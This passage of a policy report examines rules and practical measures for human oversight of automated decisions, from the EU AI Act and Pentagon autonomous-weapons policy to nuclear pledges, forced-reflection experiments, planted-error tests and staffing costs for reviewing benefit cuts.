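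The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027, to systems in the listed areas, such as benefits and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 14 shows what the EU will require, but there is no record of how well it works. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

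### American rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty in force explicitly requires a person to approve each attack, but the laws of war do place duties on people. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must call off the attack if they learn that it is. This comes close to requiring them to know what they are attacking. However, commanders can disagree about what is feasible when there are hundreds of targets a day. The United States never ratified the 1977 addition, though it accepts many of the same principles.

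The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes this wording as lacking a clear definition. In 2018 the US government told other states that the appropriate level could differ between weapons, situations and functions of the same weapon. It added that judgement doesn't require manual control, and can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

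The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for an hour, knowing what it will attack, may have exercised enough judgement. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiment described earlier, presented the 2023 version for the Pentagon. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

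The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems sets safeguards rather than a ban. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Designers must make the controls understandable to trained operators. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators must also use weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

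Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of this, since they don't think meaningful control requires approval of each action. The rule would also allow a missile defence that has to fire too quickly for human approval. But "appropriate" has no agreed minimum, so it is hard to say what would break the rule. Similar wording is common elsewhere. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

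The directive has two larger gaps. It applies only to the Department of Defense, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out, and it covers weapons but not the software that helps people choose targets. It therefore doesn't cover Maven when an officer selects each target and approves each strike. The rules are strictest for machines that attack by themselves, but people formally made the decisions in the cases of the school in Minab and the names on Israel's Lavender list.

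Even for weapons, whether a person is involved may depend on policy alone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military uses some weapons semi-autonomously even though they could operate autonomously. Commanders could remove the human from these without new hardware.

### The 2026 revision and Congress

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and the deadline passed in early September.

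AI has changed enough since January 2023 to justify revising the Pentagon's policy from that month. The worry is that the Pentagon might drop some requirements to save time. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent harm if a revision shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. He also asked about recommendations from software that supports targeting decisions.

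The Senate Armed Services Committee responded with draft rules of its own, which would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. The Arms Control Association's article describes several duties that would give the phrase more content:

- Operators could supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control.
- They would receive adequate data about what the weapon was doing.
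- The system would keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The last two would be especially useful because the known military cases are a biased sample, as an earlier section explained. A collection that included routine near misses would let analysts count the errors that operators caught as well as those they missed. However, the committee gave the job of testing these systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill is meant to regulate autonomous weapons, not to restrain their spread.

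The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

### UN talks after the November 2026 conference

Most governments want binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported 98 states in support midway through a UN review conference in Geneva in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

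Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the proposal as it got weaker over five days:

1. A clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. A dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
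3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were discussing a text that would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

An expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The UN therefore still has no treaty on autonomous weapons and no agreed process that is certain to produce one.

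Løvold supports a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, as does the headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But in Løvold's account, it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate" at the end. The best argument for the two governments' position is that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. However, those laws don't settle how much a person has to know about a target that a machine selects, and a new protocol could.

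Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside Geneva, in a forum where no state has a veto. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might still influence armies and manufacturers, but it wouldn't bind those two states, which resisted one in Geneva. It also wouldn't guarantee effective checks, because a treaty that banned attacks without human approval could still leave an officer with 20 seconds for each target.

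### Nuclear pledges cover the last step

The United States has been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Counting Britain and France, at least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some pledge of human control. These pledges are political, with no penalty for breaking them and no arrangements for inspection.

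American law has moved in the same direction. A defence act of December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further and ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

These commitments rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which is worth doing, but they cover only the final decision. Before a leader chooses, sensors detect something, software or staff assess whether it is an attack, and advisers present options. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all began in the warning stage. An AI system could wrongly report an attack at that stage without anyone breaking these commitments. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, which left the launch to an official in a bunker,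 could arguably have satisfied them.

A leader could also consult an AI model about a nuclear threat without breaking the 2024 statement, even though models in the benchmark study described earlier often gave different recommendations when researchers repeated the same prompt. The Senate draft leaves out the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

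In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, as well as carrying it out. This wording is broad enough that warning and advice could both count as informing a decision. But "involvement" may mean only that someone watches a screen, and the three countries didn't specify in the promise which actions are critical.

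The other pledges may be deliberately narrow. Governments may want AI in their warning systems because it could detect a real launch sooner or identify a false alarm, and banning it could make things worse. A more useful promise might be that no leader will receive an attack warning until people have checked it against a separate source. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that human launch authority needs operational safeguards as well as a political principle.

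On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The proposal isn't a treaty, and no other country has to accept it. Disclosure and independent checks may be the most valuable parts, because a government can endorse human control without changing anything.

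### What anyone could verify

The rules differ in how much they require of an effective check:

| Rule | Power | Knowledge | Time | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | In guidance | In guidance | No | No |
| Article 14 and related duties | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly | Only awareness of automation bias |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | Yes | Limits on the weapon, no minimum for the person | A duty of care |
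| Senate committee's draft | Yes | Yes | No minimum | General responsibility for the use of force |
| 2024 US–China statement | Yes | No | No | No |

Formal power is the easiest of the four to verify. An inspector can read a procedure and see who may refuse. Knowledge is harder to verify, because a training certificate doesn't prove that someone can recognise an error.

The time spent on each decision is good evidence of whether a person reviewed it, though the rules neglect it. Doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims, or about 100 hours in total. If reading a file takes two minutes, reading them all would take 10,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 30 doctors. A regulator with the staff list and the log could tell that nobody had read most of the files, without knowing whether any refusal was wrong.

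Inspectors can look for pressure on staff, since they can't observe motives directly. They can ask whether staff must justify overrides but not approvals, whether managers set targets for refusals, and what happened to the last person who objected. An inspector who had asked this at Australia's welfare department would have found that its lawyers had warned against Robodebt's calculation before the scheme began.

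In Europe, data protection authorities and courts can investigate a suspected breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, usually after someone complains. National market authorities will enforce Article 14 of the AI Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but most makers of the listed high-risk systems will first assess their own compliance. The AI Act also requires organisations to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an appeal takes a year.

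Military oversight is much less open. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed under Directive 3000.09. Congress could demand the records in secret, and the Senate draft would give it more material to review, but the public would still depend on what officials chose to release.

No outside body can do the same for nuclear weapons. American legislators could inspect their own country's procedures but not China's, which satellites can't reveal either. Two governments could explain to each other how their officers confirm a warning, as NORAD officers did in 1979 by contacting the radar stations. But this would also reveal how long the check takes and which communication links it depends on, which an attacker would want to know.

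## Measures meant to make oversight real, and the tests of them

A law can require an overseer, but an organisation still has to arrange the work so that the overseer catches errors. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly in short experiments and seldom on officials at work. The results are mixed, and nearly every measure takes extra time.

### Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer

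People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it. To prevent this, an agency can make overseers record their own judgement before the software displays its recommendation. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

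In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

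| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection raised the detection rate from 36% to 52%, although about half of those overrides replaced the AI's mistake with a different one. People without any AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forced reflection must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy on those questions fell from 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing functions make people rely less on correct advice. An agency might accept this if a wrong approval does much more harm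 than a wrong refusal.

The three kinds of forced reflection didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the forced versions more complex. Those who enjoy demanding thought seemed to benefit most. The share of them who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

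Forced reflection has also failed in some tests. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three measures to force reflection did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, an older randomised trial of a tool meant to counter doctors' own biases, found too little benefit to recommend the tool, though the researchers suspected that many participants hadn't properly engaged with it.

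*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) suggests why the gains from deciding before seeing a recommendation are limited. People who saw a recommendation became more willing to accept, while people who didn't see one kept a stricter standard, but neither group was better at telling correct from incorrect. Deciding first protects the overseer's own judgement, so how much it helps depends on how good that judgement is.

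A prompt to reflect also has to require something specific. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They often missed the defects yet felt very confident, partly because they ran generic checks that produced no evidence about the fault. A benefits officer who only has to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this case" could easily do the same. An officer who has to name the payslip that confirms the claimant's income would find it harder to answer without looking at it.

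### Explanations and stated confidence

Overseers who don't know why a system recommends something have little to check. Designers therefore add explanations, but these can make decisions worse. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong advice made their choices significantly less accurate when it came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

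*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Suppose software recommends stopping a benefit because of undeclared income. If the explanation lists "age" and "employment history" as the main factors, the officer has to redo the whole assessment to check the recommendation. If it shows the payslip next to the claimant's declaration, the officer might be able to check it in a minute.

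Giving people only part of an explanation, so that they have to think, doesn't seem to work better than giving them all of it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting text. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

Software can also display a confidence level. This made no significant difference in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had a more encouraging result. In it, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating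 and a coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light averaged the ratings of three AI models from different families, so the doctors may have done better because they had more information, not because they thought harder. Averaging the ratings is a cheap way to get a second opinion, but if all three models had learned the same outdated medical advice, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

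### Planted errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its staff catch by planting some. The EDPS recommends the approach used in Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times. Security screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. This keeps them alert and measures their detection rate.

*EduPanel* (2026) ran such a test. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. At the overall rates, if a system errs 1% of the time, the check is worthwhile under the earlier cost model only if an error does at least about 22 times as much harm as a false veto.

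The experts also noticed errors without acting on them. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances with a planted error and 17% of those where the AI was right. A test should therefore record whether overseers change the decision as well as whether they have doubts.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting errors in cases that someone has otherwise verified, and counting false alarms as well as misses. Nuclear reactor operators already face simulated emergencies when they requalify. Building realistic cases takes work, and if reviewers miss a planted error, the organisation has to withdraw it before it harms someone.

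### Enough time for each case

A limit on cases per hour is meant to prevent bulk refusals like those at the insurer Cigna. The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

A minimum review time makes a real check possible but doesn't guarantee a better one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed, and that the effect may depend on the task. Staff can also leave a file open while they do something else, so an agency would still need to plant errors to find out whether they were using the time to check. A minimum review time also requires more staff or fewer decisions.

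### A second reviewer and the freedom to refuse

Two people can work in sequence, with one confirming the other's decision, or in parallel, with neither seeing the other's. The choice matters because people defer to colleagues as well as to machines. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, together they catch 68%, at almost the same labor cost.

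Separate data matters at least as much as a second reviewer. NORAD officers used it to expose the false alarm of 1979. Adding a second reviewer can also make both reviewers less careful. When researchers applied the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that neither would feel responsible.

Even a reviewer who spots an error may not feel free to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

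Small obstacles can also discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend requiring a written reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, so that paperwork doesn't discourage overrides.

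Freedom to refuse won't help if staff believe that their employer wants the unfair result. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received recommendations from either a fair or an unfair system. According to the EDPS, those given fair recommendations were no more inclined to follow them, and the professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Protecting people who refuse will also produce some extra false vetoes. Managers can review those afterwards, but punishing honest mistakes would remove the protection.

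### Training, and practice without the machine

The EDPS wants training to include examples of the system failing, and cites research in which seeing such failures reduced automation bias. Green doubts that training can eliminate the bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that organisations should rotate overseers between tasks, preserve their skill in the underlying work, and teach them to recognise their own fatigue.

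To limit the skill loss described earlier, staff can do some cases without the software, which also shows how much the organisation depends on it. In a hypothetical example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, an organisation catches 91.1% of errors with its automated checker and 50.0% without it, with a false-alarm rate of 5% in both cases. A manager who saw only the higher figure wouldn't know that half of the errors would get through if the checker failed. Staff may do worse without the software, so closed cases with known answers are safer to practise on than live ones.

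### Publishing override and error rates

An outside audit of VioGén, software used in Spain to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the software's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone can't show how carefully the officers checked the recommendations.

Auditors can estimate how many errors get through by re-examining a random sample of the cases where the person and the software agreed. If they re-examine 300 approvals and find three mistakes, the estimated error rate among approvals is 1%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 2.9%.

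The EDPS warns that sampling comes too late for people already harmed by a decision and can miss errors that affect a small group. It suggests checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases. If override rates are published, a manager who wants a respectable rate can tell staff to override more. Publishing the rates of wrong approvals and false vetoes as well would make this easier to detect.

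### Justifying a system before using it

All of these measures take the system for granted. Green would make a government agency justify it first, in a written report. Some uses would be off limits however well they worked. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and how reliable and open to inspection the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
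|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

Before relying on people to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to show that they can. It would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then test the staff who would do the job. It would adopt the algorithm only if these tests showed better decisions, and would keep monitoring afterwards because people's behaviour changes. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before the algorithm was used.

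The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded.

This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system instead of the clerk who checks it. It might have stopped Robodebt, since officials would have had to defend income averaging in public. But the officials who kept legal advice from the Cabinet might have kept it from the public too. A majority can also approve a system that mainly harms an unpopular minority, such as people on benefits, so courts would still be needed. Armies couldn't publish everything, though a legislative committee could examine the tests in secret.

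### Oversight in layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, they might work like this:

- **Real-time oversight.** A radiologist corrects a wrong report before anyone treats the patient.
- **Systemic oversight.** Developers and safety officers look at many cases together, find that the AI often fails with a certain type of patient, and retrain it or restrict its use.
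- **Compliance oversight.** A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, and can order retraining after patients report problems.

The people in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. To monitor it, they need information they can access, notice and interpret. To intervene, they need the ability to act and an action that would work in the circumstances. Information also has to pass between the layers. A radiologist who corrects the same fault every day without telling the developers protects only their own patients.

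The researchers applied a planning template based on this framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, such as those of the two hiring overseers. This is evidence that the template helps with planning, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors. The researchers list how to evaluate oversight as an open problem.

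The EDPS's 2025 guidance is more practical and recommends many of the measures above. It also advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The guidance borrows the idea of "institutionalised distrust" from Johann Laux, a legal scholar, who argues that institutions should plan for overseers who make mistakes or serve their own interests. For example, institutions could rotate auditors, have several people decide together, publish tests of how well oversight works, and make sure people can challenge the result in court.

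### Redesigning the approval of a benefit cut

Suppose an agency's software recommends 1,000 benefit cuts each working day, 50 of them wrong. Three caseworkers split the reviews, spending a minute on each. They catch 10 of the 50 errors, so 40 people a day wrongly lose their benefits. They also block about 10 correct cuts.

In a redesigned process, a caseworker reads the file and records a judgement before seeing the recommendation, then gives a reason for agreeing or disagreeing. If the caseworker approves the cut, a colleague contacts the claimant or an employer for evidence that isn't in the file. The cut takes effect only if both agree. The agency also plants 20 false cases a day in the first step and withdraws any that caseworkers approve.

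| Step | Minutes per case | Cases per day | Hours per day | Staff, at 6 hours of review each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and decide | 15 | 1,020 | 255 | 43 |
| Get outside evidence | 20 | 932 | 311 | 52 |

Suppose the first step catches 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly blocks 38 correct cuts, and the second catches 16 of the remaining 20 and wrongly blocks 18 correct cuts. Four people a day would then wrongly lose their benefits instead of 40, but the agency would need 95 caseworkers instead of three.

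If a caseworker costs £250 a day, the 92 extra staff cost about £640 for each wrongful cut they prevent. Adding £400 for each of the 46 additional false vetoes raises this to £1,150. A family that wrongly loses £400 a month for six months loses £2,400, so the redesign would be worth the money under these assumptions. It might not be worth it if the agency already corrected most mistakes within a month.

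The planted cases would give the agency 400 results in 20 working days, enough to estimate a 60% detection rate to within about five percentage points. Each caseworker in the first step would see only about nine of them, too few to judge anyone individually.

The agency could get some of the same benefit more cheaply. If 30 of the 50 daily errors came from one fault, such as averaging income over a year, fixing it would remove as many errors as the 43 caseworkers in the first step catch. The agency could also choose software that is better at identifying its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day and 34 minutes per review, that difference would occupy nine caseworkers.

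### The speed for which people bought the system

Hiring 95 people to check the software's decisions would slow it down, and for some agencies that is probably reason enough not to buy it. But if a system saves money only when nobody checks it properly, part of the saving comes from the people it wrongly harms.

Speed can mean the number of decisions in a day or the delay before each one, and more staff can keep up the number. Suppose two analysts with separate sources each spend 30 minutes on a proposed strike, and a lawyer and a commander each spend five. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day would then take 1,167 hours of work, or 146 people working eight hours each. In the exercises described earlier, about 20 people using the Maven targeting software matched a cell that once had more than 2,000. Adding 146 reviewers would still leave the cell at less than a tenth of its former size. The comparison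 is rough because those exercises may have involved fewer targets, and trained analysts are harder to find than money. But it suggests that an army could check its targets much more carefully and still keep most of the labour it had saved.

Adding staff can't remove the delay. Half an hour matters little for a building that has been on a target list for years, but a lot for a mobile rocket launcher about to fire. An army could require the full check for fixed targets and a shorter one for mobile targets, provided commanders couldn't label everything urgent. If a missile will arrive in a minute, no version of this check is fast enough, and people have to set the conditions for firing beforehand.

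### When a limit or a ban protects better

An agency that can afford only 20 caseworkers could still use the redesigned process if it capped benefit cuts at about 210 a day. The other claimants would keep their benefits until a caseworker had time to review their cases. Without a cap, managers would be tempted to shorten each review to clear the queue.

Other limits apply to the decision itself. Designers could prevent software from calculating a debt from averaged income, or from proposing a strike on a building without a recent image of it. Such rules apply to every case and aren't subject to fatigue, but they cover only dangers that someone foresaw, and they depend on good data. For example, a rule that only checked the no-strike list might not have protected the school in Minab, whose record was apparently out of date.

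A ban makes the most sense when an error would be catastrophic and no reviewer could find it in time, as with a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. A ban can also cover only some uses of a system. Michigan's investigators, for example, might have found the state's error-prone fraud software useful for leads, but the state should not have let it impose penalties.

Green would also ban some uses that work as intended. A perfect human check would reduce false matches in police facial recognition, but it would also make surveillance more effective, which many opponents object to. Others may think catching more criminals justifies this. A reviewer who checks one match at a time can't settle this disagreement about what the police should be allowed to do.
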